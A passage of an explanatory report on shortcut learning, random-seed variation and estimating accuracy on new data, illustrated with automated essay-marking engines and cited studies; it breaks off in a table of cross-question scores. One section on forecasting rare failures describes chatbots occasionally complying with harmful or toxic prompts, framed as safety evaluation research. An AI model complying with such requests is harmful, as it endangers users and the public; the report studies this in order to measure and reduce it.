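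So the random starting values determine the score of the short, well-argued essay. If $a$ starts at 0.3 and $b$ at 0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, and the essay gets 3.8. If they start at 0.1 and 0.7, they end at 0.2 and 0.8, and it gets 2.6. The order of the training essays makes no difference in this example, but it does in a neural network, the kind of model behind modern language and image systems. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, and the effect of each adjustment depends on the ones before it.

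Training also tends to favour features that are easy to extract. Counting words is simple, but a network has to build a measure of argument from many intermediate steps, and at the start of training it might contain only a faint version of that measure. Suppose the network's signal for argument is a tenth as strong as its signal for length, so that its score is $a(0.1A) + bL$, and both weights start at zero. Then $a$ grows a tenth as fast as $b$, and each unit of $a$ also adds only a tenth as much to the score. When training ends, 99% of the score comes from length, and the short, well-argued essay gets 2.03. By then the error on the training essays is zero, so further training would not improve the model's measure of argument.

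Real networks are more complicated, but Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, cite several studies in which the standard algorithms favoured simple functions. They add that the most common measure of classification error tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The network's design also matters because it makes some features easier to compute than others.

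*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example from medicine. The researchers trained networks to detect tumours in two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue: ordinary colour images of stained tissue, and infrared images, which record the tissue's chemistry in ten channels. A network trained on the stained images got 83.9% of held-out cases right, but one trained on the infrared images got only 76.4%. When the researchers used a program to convert the infrared images into stained-looking ones, a network trained on the converted images got 83.2% right, so the infrared images contained most of the information in the stained ones.

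To find out why, the researchers removed all spatial detail from the images, leaving only an average colour or chemical reading, and trained the networks again. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images. The infrared network had gained almost nothing from the shape and texture of the tissue. The overall chemical reading was easy to use and worked fairly well, so the network learned to rely on it. Without the stained images for comparison, an accuracy of 76.4% would not have looked suspicious.

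### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out data but fails on data unlike it. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but it does no better than guessing when the shapes appear in other positions, because it has learned to classify them by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the held-out pictures, because the moons are smaller. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of a picture alike, would not have learned the position rule.

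A model learns a shortcut only if its training data contain a cue that happens to predict the answer and training leads the model to use it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals have far more pneumonia patients than others, so the system could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. A scoring engine could similarly rely on any sign that an essay comes from a strong school, such as an essay plan that its teachers hand out.

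A correlation between an automated marker's scores and a superficial feature does not prove that the marker uses a shortcut. Candidates who speak for longer often do speak better English, and human markers' scores reflect that. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) therefore used human scores as the reference in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. They found that the scores of two automated markers of learners' spoken English correlated more strongly with features a candidate could exploit than the human scores did. A new training criterion brought the correlation closer to the human level. The same comparison can be made for essay markers and essay length, but it works only for features that somebody has thought to measure.

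### What happens when developers train the same model again

The most direct way to study underspecification is to repeat the training and change only the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If the training data determined the model's behaviour, every run would give much the same result.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times. Developers usually build such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task with a smaller set of examples. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

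The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. On held-out examples, the 100 models got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of examples on average. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch those that answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words. Some pairs swapped the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. On another type of sentence, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

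Some of the failures were consistent across models. "The student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't imply "the student stopped the doctor", but no model got more than 4% of such pairs right. A developer could have discovered that weakness by testing any one of the 100 models. To learn how a model handled swapped subjects and objects, a developer would have had to test the particular model that was going into use. Agreement between several copies of a model also doesn't prove that they are right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

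D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times, and found that the pretraining seed mattered as well. They also found large differences between copies in other fields:

- **Photographs.** Fifty copies of an image classifier got 75.9% of held-out pictures right, with a standard deviation between copies of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.
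- **Pronouns.** A hundred models that worked out whom a pronoun refers to got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. The correlation between their gender assumptions about occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy said almost nothing about where in that range it fell.
- **Kidney injury.** Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury from the records of US hospital patients. When the researchers altered the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different cases.

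The evidence was weaker for some of the other systems. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary in accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most types. In the language tests, a model that did better than others on one kind of difficult sentence was usually not much better on the other kinds. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. An exam board that retrains its scoring engine every year would need to repeat its stress tests each time, even if it changed nothing else.

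### Newer models

BERT is much smaller than today's language models and was trained on far less text. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so recent evidence on the effects of random seeds comes mainly from small models and from retraining parts of larger ones.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates and had to form their own internal map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The final test mixed cities from both groups.

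All 278 models finished pretraining with errors within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89% of held-out angles right, but accuracy on the mixed cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%. Choosing the tenth of models with the lowest pretraining error (27 models) would have found only two of those 15. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. A good result also depended on the combination of starting weights and data order, so starting weights that worked well with one order did not stay good with another.

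This is mostly an artificial task, but pretraining matters in practice too, because companies that fine-tune scoring engines from the same public language model may all inherit its weaknesses. An exam board that buys a second engine to check the first should ask whether the two share a pretrained model.

The seed can also matter on an ordinary benchmark. In an experiment reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and tested each version on the same 1,000 questions. The usual margin of error for a test of that size, which allows for luck in the choice of questions, is 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation between training runs was about twice as large. The margin of error on a held-out test therefore applies to the model tested and can be far too narrow for a retrained one.

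Two studies found shortcuts in much larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best often relied on misleading cues in the scene. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects and do worse when a familiar pattern appears with an unfamiliar subject. The evidence is less certain for the largest models in that study, GPT-4o and Llama-4, because the researchers could not confirm what data those models had learned from. The study also didn't test models that reason at length before answering. These results show that shortcuts persisted despite large increases in model size and training data, but not how often today's best models use them.

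### Does more varied data remove the problem?

In the toy case it does, provided the data vary in the right way. One short, well-argued essay is enough to determine $w$. An experiment by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also supports this. They replaced the last layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random weights and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all the models failed even to answer in the right format. At 10%, the models split into a group that failed and a group that had learned the format, depending on the seed. Above 20%, all 80 had learned it.

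More data of the same kind help much less. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because most photographs of cows show them on grass. D'Amour and colleagues tested an image model pretrained on about 300 million pictures. It classified 86.2% of held-out pictures correctly, far more than the smaller classifier did, but its copies still differed in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points on low-contrast pictures compared with 0.1 on held-out ones.

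Developers who suspect that a model relies on essay length can collect essays in which length and quality of argument vary separately. To rule out every shortcut, they would have to separate all the features that go together in their data. Just 20 features, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Most of these never appear in student essays, and people would have to score the essays that contain the rest.

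The timing of the varied data may also matter. Yang and Park pretrained some models on statements that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then supplied the missing comparisons in a later round of training. None of the 25 runs did well on the mixed-city task. We can't infer from this experiment alone that large language models behave the same way, but if they do, adding a few hundred unusual essays during fine-tuning might not repair a gap left by pretraining.

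Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether removing a shortcut lowers held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues argue that it need not when the cause is underspecification, since by definition an equally accurate model without the shortcut exists. Their kidney model was just as accurate on held-out data without the time of day as an input. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, training on artificial examples made models better at resisting unfamiliar misleading cues but lowered their overall performance. Perhaps those cues were useful on ordinary images, as the ink around the skin lesions was, or perhaps the extra training was imperfect. A developer can find out which by measuring both kinds of accuracy before and after the change.

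### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Larger models are more likely to learn a difficult rule. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model three times the size, every run learned the multiple-choice format, whereas only some of the smaller model's runs had learned it from the same mixture. They also trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Single-layer networks always failed on the longer numbers, despite perfect scores on the lengths used in training. With more layers, only some runs succeeded, and the share that did rose with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps in ability to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task. In models with 14 million to 410 million weights, that moment came at random.

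These experiments are good evidence that larger models are more likely to succeed on a given task. But a model that marks essays can have the capacity to judge an argument and still not use it. If length predicts the human scores in the fine-tuning data, a large model can use length to fit those scores as easily as a small one. The infrared networks in Oh and colleagues' experiment did not use the shape of the tissue, even though they had spare capacity, since removing or resetting parts of them did little harm.

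A larger model isn't necessarily more consistent from one training run to the next, either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on one task. After allowing for luck in the choice of test questions, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Large BERT models were notoriously unstable in fine-tuning, so this result is not a reason to expect a tenfold difference in current models.

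### Could inspecting the model reveal which rule it learned?

The length model and the argument model give the same answers on all the available essays, but they calculate them differently. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is calculating by examining its internal values, and in principle this could distinguish the two models before either scores an unusual essay.

There is some evidence that a network's internals contain information that its test scores don't. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found internal differences between those of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words. Yang and Park applied a simple statistical test to the internal values of their models before fine-tuning. The top tenth by this test included seven of the 15 models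 that later did well on mixed cities, compared with two in the top tenth by pretraining error. Even so, about three-quarters of the models the test picked out did badly.

Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal values raised their accuracy on mixed cities to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate its outputs left accuracy at about 7%, even though the outputs became more alike. So the difference that mattered was in the internal values, and comparing answers on familiar data would not have revealed it.

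*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model's internal workings can predict its individual failures. Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier research had found where such a network stores the result of comparing the price with the limits. For each new question, Huang and colleagues copied this stored result into the model while it worked on other questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, the comparison had probably produced that answer, so they predicted that the answer was right.

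The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. When they replaced the dollar signs with lira signs, their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests on altered questions. Its advantage was smaller when researchers knew less about how the model solved the task. On multiple-choice exam questions with a distracting passage added, it scored 0.81 and confidence 0.77. In one test of following instructions, confidence scored higher, 0.93 to 0.86.

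The method is hard to apply to essay marking because it starts from a known description of the correct solution. There is a clear procedure for checking whether a price lies between two limits, but not for judging the quality of an argument, so researchers would not know which result to look for inside an essay-marking model.

Underspecification can also affect how researchers interpret a model's internal workings. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data include doctors, all of them male, but no other men. A neuron, one of the network's calculating units, is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. It might represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers cannot determine which from the training data. Lee and colleagues also describe a real case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify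 an internal feature linked to a chatbot's refusals. The feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

The toy essay marker has the same problem. A neuron that is active for long, well-argued essays could be responding to length or argument, and the researcher needs a short, well-argued essay to find out. Once the researcher has that essay, it is easier to have the engine score it than to study the neuron. Interpretability would be more useful if it revealed a feature nobody had suspected, because people could then write essays that vary that feature and see whether the scores change.

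## Estimating accuracy on new data before anyone has marked it

Two models with the same held-out accuracy can behave very differently on particular kinds of unfamiliar input, but their overall accuracy on new data is often easy to predict. In many experiments, the accuracy of hundreds of models fell according to one simple rule when the data changed. If scoring engines followed such a rule, an exam board could estimate how often an engine would fail on new essays, but not which ones.

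### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to modern neural networks, on held-out data and on data that differed from their training data. For many pairs of datasets, plotting each model's two accuracies against each other gave points that fell almost exactly on a line. Among 1,060 models tested on new photographs collected to imitate an existing test set, held-out accuracy explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 98% among 162 models tested on satellite images taken several years after the training images, with each model scored on the region of the world where it did worst. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind changed its accuracies but kept it on the line.

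The line is straightest on what statisticians call the probit scale. This replaces an accuracy with the number $z$ that a standard bell curve falls below with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Suppose that for essays from a new country the line is

$$z^{te} = 0.8\,z^{tr} - 0.4$$

where $z^{tr}$ comes from an engine's held-out accuracy and $z^{te}$ from its accuracy on the new essays.

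| Held-out accuracy | $z^{tr}$ | $z^{te}$ | Accuracy on new essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.63 | 73% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 82% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.24 | 89% |

Raising accuracy on held-out essays from 90% to 95% halves the errors there and removes about a third of the errors on the new essays. Among engines on this line, the one with the best held-out score is also the best choice for the new country.

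Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. Suppose an engine adds up an essay's features and passes the essay if the total is above a cut-off. If the totals for essays that deserve to pass form a bell curve, the share it gets right depends on $z$, the number of standard deviations between the centre of the curve and the cut-off. Suppose that in the new essays the centre is 10% closer to the cut-off and the spread is 12.5% wider. Every engine's $z$ is then multiplied by 0.9/1.125, or 0.8. The proof still holds if the data also move in another direction, as long as that direction is random and unrelated to what the models learned. When a shortcut stops working, the data move in a direction that some models depend on, so the proof no longer applies.

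To find the line, someone also has to mark some of the new data and test several models on it. Even Miller and colleagues found datasets without such a line. For example, models with 95% held-out accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue samples got anywhere from about 50% to 95% right on samples from a new hospital. We would expect this pattern from underspecification.

### When better models do worse

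Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same tumour data. They took ten networks that differed in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the networks, the versions with slightly higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer in another 24,000 models that they trained to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse relationships of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

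A shortcut can produce this result. Imagine an engine that only decides whether an essay passes. Judging by argument, it is right 80% of the time on both old and new essays. Judging by length, it is right 90% of the time on old essays but only 40% of the time on new ones, because the new students have learned to pad. If it judges a share $s$ of essays by length and the rest by argument, its accuracies are

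$$\text{held-out} = 80\% + 10s \text{ points}, \qquad \text{new} = 80\% - 40s \text{ points}$$

Each one-point gain on held-out essays comes with a four-point drop on new ones. Developers who keep the version with the best held-out score will therefore choose the one that scores worst on the new students' essays.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney's team plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line.

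Errors in the training data can also reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 versions of several networks on satellite images in which the region helped to predict the label. With correct labels, models that did better on held-out images also did better on new ones. The researchers then corrupted each label with a probability of 50%. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on new images. Among models that did not fit every label, the relationship was weaker but still positive.

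A model has to use some irrelevant detail of a mislabelled example to reproduce its wrong label. A model that has memorised many wrong labels depends on many such details, and when they change in new data, their effects can add up to a wrong answer. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, a larger training set with the same rate of wrong labels raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new data, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

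This matters for essay marking, where trained markers often disagree. But half the labels in the satellite experiment were deliberately corrupted, whereas human markers who disagree are usually only a point apart. A developer can reduce the risk by stopping training before the engine reproduces every human score exactly.

### Averages that hide failing groups

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line is common because of the test sets used, so it doesn't show that shortcuts do little harm in practice. A test set reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in it, and in most of the popular test sets they examined, models still followed the line. They recommend looking for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic. For essay marking, a sudden change in students'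 access to chatbots might be such an event.

The average score on a test set can hide the problem even when the set contains the right examples. Suppose two engines mark 1,000 new essays, 600 from city schools and 400 from rural ones.

| | City essays correct | Rural essays correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine 1 | 480 of 600 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 68% |
| Engine 2 | 450 of 600 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 75% |

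Engine 2 is better overall and worse for most of the students.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern on a large scale. They trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Accuracy on held-out data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the full set of new X-rays. But a search program found 55,000 of the new X-rays (77%) on which models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60. In a collection of 52,823 online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, a set with this reversed relationship made up about half the total. In a collection of sketches, the largest such set was only 6% of the total.

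Because a search through so many combinations could find a reversed set by luck, the researchers chose the sets using some models and measured the correlations on others. Random sets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and sets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the reversed sets were not just hard cases. But the search needs the correct answers for the new data, so an exam board could not use it on unmarked essays. The sets also don't always match a recognisable group. Among the X-rays, a category of less common conditions of the lung lining made up 68% of the reversed set, compared with 61% of all the X-rays.

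Some general-purpose models not specially trained for these tasks did not show the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of robustness, since the models' training data may have included the test data, or may be equally unlike the old and the new data.

### Using agreement between models

Marking new essays is expensive, but collecting them costs little. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the unmarked essays alone.

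*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows a line too. Agreement is how often the two networks give the same answer, so it can be measured on both held-out data and new data without knowing the correct answers. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did as well, with almost the same slope and intercept. On the satellite images, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. On the tumour images, neither followed a clear line.

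An exam board could use this finding as follows:

1. Train several networks on the same human-scored essays and measure their accuracy on held-out essays.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the held-out essays and on the unmarked new ones.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. If the points are widely scattered, stop, because the estimate is likely to be poor.
5. Otherwise, apply the line to each network's held-out accuracy.

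Suppose three pairs of engines agree on 88%, 92% and 96% of held-out essays and on 71%, 77% and 84% of the new ones. These points lie on the line from the earlier example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4. We can therefore estimate, before anyone has marked the new essays, that an engine with 90% held-out accuracy should get about 73% of them right.

Where agreement followed a line, Baek and colleagues' estimates were within two percentage points of the true error rate on average. The lines for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks; with older kinds of model, they could differ. No theory yet fully explains why the lines match even for neural networks, so it is hard to know in advance when they will stop matching.

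### Using thresholds on confidence

A different approach needs only one model, as long as it gives each answer a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold so that the share of held-out answers scoring above it equals the model's held-out accuracy. They then estimate accuracy on the new data as the share of new answers scoring above the same threshold.

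For example, suppose an engine scores ten held-out essays and gets eight right, with confidence scores of 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.81, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97. The threshold is set at 0.62 so that eight essays fall above it, matching the number the engine got right. They needn't be the same eight essays, because the method uses only the totals. If 600 of 1,000 new essays have confidence scores above 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 60%. Garg and colleagues report that the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

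This method fails when a model is confidently wrong. With a threshold of 95%, it would have estimated that Shen and colleagues' AI-writing detector was 99.4% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of writing, when only 69% of the detector's confident verdicts were right.

*ODP-Bench* compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 models. A method passed on a dataset if it ranked the models in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.7. Agreement passed on 20 of the 29 datasets and the confidence threshold on 19. Both passed on the two text datasets, which consisted of product reviews and online comments. On two sets of artificially blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, nine of the ten methods passed.

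The results were much worse on the three datasets that tested models on a group for which a shortcut failed. No method passed on more than one of them, and some ranked the models almost backwards. One dataset tested whether models could recognise blond hair in pictures of blond men. Most blond people in the training data were women, so models confidently classified the men as not blond. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, the correlation was −0.53 for agreement and 0.05 for the confidence threshold. A board worried about a minority of its candidates would be relying on these methods where they are weakest.

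A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of accuracy. If three engines get 80%, 75% and 70% of new essays right, a method that predicts 95%, 94% and 93% has a perfect rank correlation. Those predictions can be used to choose an engine, but not to decide whether any of the engines is accurate enough.

### Two worlds that look the same

All these methods use only marked old essays, unmarked new essays and the models themselves. Two situations could be identical in all of these but differ in the correct scores for the new essays, so that the engine is right on 85% of the new essays in one and 65% in the other. Any method must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 75% would be wrong by ten points in each, and any other estimate would be wrong by more than ten points in at least one. More unmarked essays or a more sophisticated calculation cannot solve this problem.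 Baek and colleagues accept that no method can always work without assumptions.

A new rubric can create this situation. If the board changes the rubric while the essays stay the same, the engines agree with each other as often as before. The points for agreement fall perfectly on a line, so the method passes its own check and predicts that accuracy will stay at 85%. The confidence scores don't change either, so both methods would miss a 20-point fall in accuracy.

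The same uncertainty arises if the marking standard hasn't changed but the old data lack some kind of essay, such as the short, well-argued ones in the toy example. A board can estimate accuracy on the new essays from the old marks only if it assumes that the standard is the same and that the old data include enough of every kind of new essay. It can then count some held-out essays more heavily than others. If second-language writers are 5% of the held-out data and 50% of the new candidates, each of their essays counts ten times. The forecast for the college with a different mix of students used a simple form of this method.

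### A bound with a term that needs marks

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the best-known mathematical limit on how badly a model can do on new data. Let $R(f)$ be the share of essays that model $f$ scores wrongly, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models the developers might have trained. Then

$$R^{te}(f) \le R^{tr}(f) + D + \lambda$$

where

$$D = \max_{g,h \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P^{te}\big(g(X) \ne h(X)\big) - P^{tr}\big(g(X) \ne h(X)\big) \right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ R^{tr}(h) + R^{te}(h) \right]$$

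A model's error on new essays is at most the sum of three numbers: its error on old essays, the largest change from old essays to new ones in how often any two models disagree, and the lowest combined error that a single model could achieve on both sets.

The proof is short. Call the model with the lowest combined error $h^*$. On a new essay, $f$ can be wrong only if it disagrees with $h^*$ or if $h^*$ is wrong too, so

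$$R^{te}(f) \le P^{te}(f \ne h^*) + R^{te}(h^*)$$

The rate at which $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on new essays is at most $D$ higher than on old ones. On old essays they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which gives

$$P^{te}(f \ne h^*) \le R^{tr}(f) + R^{tr}(h^*) + D$$

Substituting this into the line above gives the bound.

Held-out essays provide an estimate of $R^{tr}(f)$. Unmarked new essays provide some information about $D$, because measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct scores. If the length model and the argument model agree on every old essay but disagree on 30% of the new ones, $D$ is at least 30%. For large neural networks, $D$ may be close to 100%, because they are flexible enough that some pair will agree on nearly all the old essays and disagree on nearly all the new ones. In that case the bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful.

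Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without marks on the new essays. Under the changed rubric, $D$ is zero because the essays are the same. The correct score has changed for 20% of them, and any model must get each of those wrong under one rubric or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 20%. With an old error of 15%, the bound is at least 35%, which is the worst case worked out earlier. But a board with only unmarked essays could not tell whether $\lambda$ was 20% or zero.

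Miller and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind can be precise only when accuracy is nearly the same on old and new data. They found large drops in accuracy that nevertheless followed a regular pattern. The line is more informative than the bound where it holds, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Even an accurate average can reveal little about the worst cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test on a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in actual use would include about a hundred.

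They examine a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. It measures how close a model comes to failing on each test prompt, then extrapolates from the closest calls. Suppose the failure is a response that begins with an offensive word, and $p$ is the probability of that for a given prompt. The method works in these steps:

1. Calculate $p$ for every test prompt and convert it to a risk score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
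2. Take the highest scores, for example the top ten.
3. Plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a $p$ of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least one in 10,000. These probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22 on the risk scale, so the score rises by 0.41 each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 has a score of −1.41, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.7%. A test on a few thousand prompts can produce this forecast even if none of the responses is offensive.

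The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight well beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the safer kinds and the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic. It underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 further prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60. This happened even though both sets of prompts came from the same source. A change in the kind of user could make the forecast worse.

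One proposal is to train the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3.

The method could be useful for a language model that writes feedback for students, since a program can recognise an abusive comment without knowing what mark the essay deserves. It is much harder to apply to wrong scores, because someone has to know the right score to calculate how close an engine came to giving one that was two points off.

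### What 200 marked answers provide

A board that has people mark a random sample of the new answers no longer needs to assume anything about how the old and new data are related. Suppose human markers score 200 new essays and the engine gives the same score on 146 of them, or 73%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.73 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{200}} = 0.73 \pm 0.06$$

or 67% to 79%. At five minutes an essay, the marking takes about 17 hours. If the engine's held-out accuracy was 90%, the board now knows that accuracy has fallen substantially. If an agreement estimate had predicted 85%, the board also knows that the assumptions behind that estimate were wrong.

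Precision improves slowly as the sample grows, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many essays.

| Essays marked | Margin of error at 73% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 800 | ±3 points |
| 3,200 | ±1.5 points |

The sample must be random, because the first 200 essays to arrive might all come from one region or from the best-organised schools. The interval also covers only the average across all candidates. If 10% of candidates are recent immigrants, the sample will contain only about 20 of their essays, so a board that needs to know how accurately the engine marks this group should draw a separate sample of 200 from it. Unmarked essays can also help the board decide where to mark more. If several engines disagree unusually often on essays from one test centre, it is sensible to mark more essays from that centre.

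A sample of 200 essays is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Even if none of the essays has a score two or more points off, the 95% upper limit on the rate of these errors is about 3/200, or 1.5%. In an exam with 100,000 candidates, that would allow up to 1,500 such errors.

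## Stress-testing an automated essay marker

Human marks on a random sample of an exam's answers are the best evidence of how well an engine will mark that exam, but a board can't get them until students have sat the exam. Before then, the board can run stress tests on data chosen to differ from the training data. Many of these tests reuse essays that people have already scored, so they need more computer time than marking time.

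### Leaving out whole essay questions

Suppose a board has scored essays on eight questions and will set a new one next year. If it trains an engine on a random 80% of the essays and tests it on the other 20%, all eight questions appear in both parts. The engine can do well by learning which words the best essays on each question tend to contain, and those words are little help with a new question. A better test goes like this:

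1. Set aside every essay on one question.
2. Train the engine on the other seven questions.
3. Compare its scores with the human scores on the question left out.
4. Repeat for each question, and keep the eight results separate.

This takes eight rounds of training but no new marking. Researchers often run it on ASAP, a public collection of about 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, from a 2012 competition. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, trained a separate BERT-based engine for each ASAP question and tested it on other essays on that question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned BERT on seven questions and tested it on the eighth. Both studies averaged the QWK over several scores per essay, such as overall quality and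 content.

| Question | Type of essay | QWK, same question in training | QWK, question left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive | 0.714 | 0.542 |
| 2 | Persuasive | 0.695 | 0.546 |
| 3 | Based on a source text | 0.697 | 0.574 |
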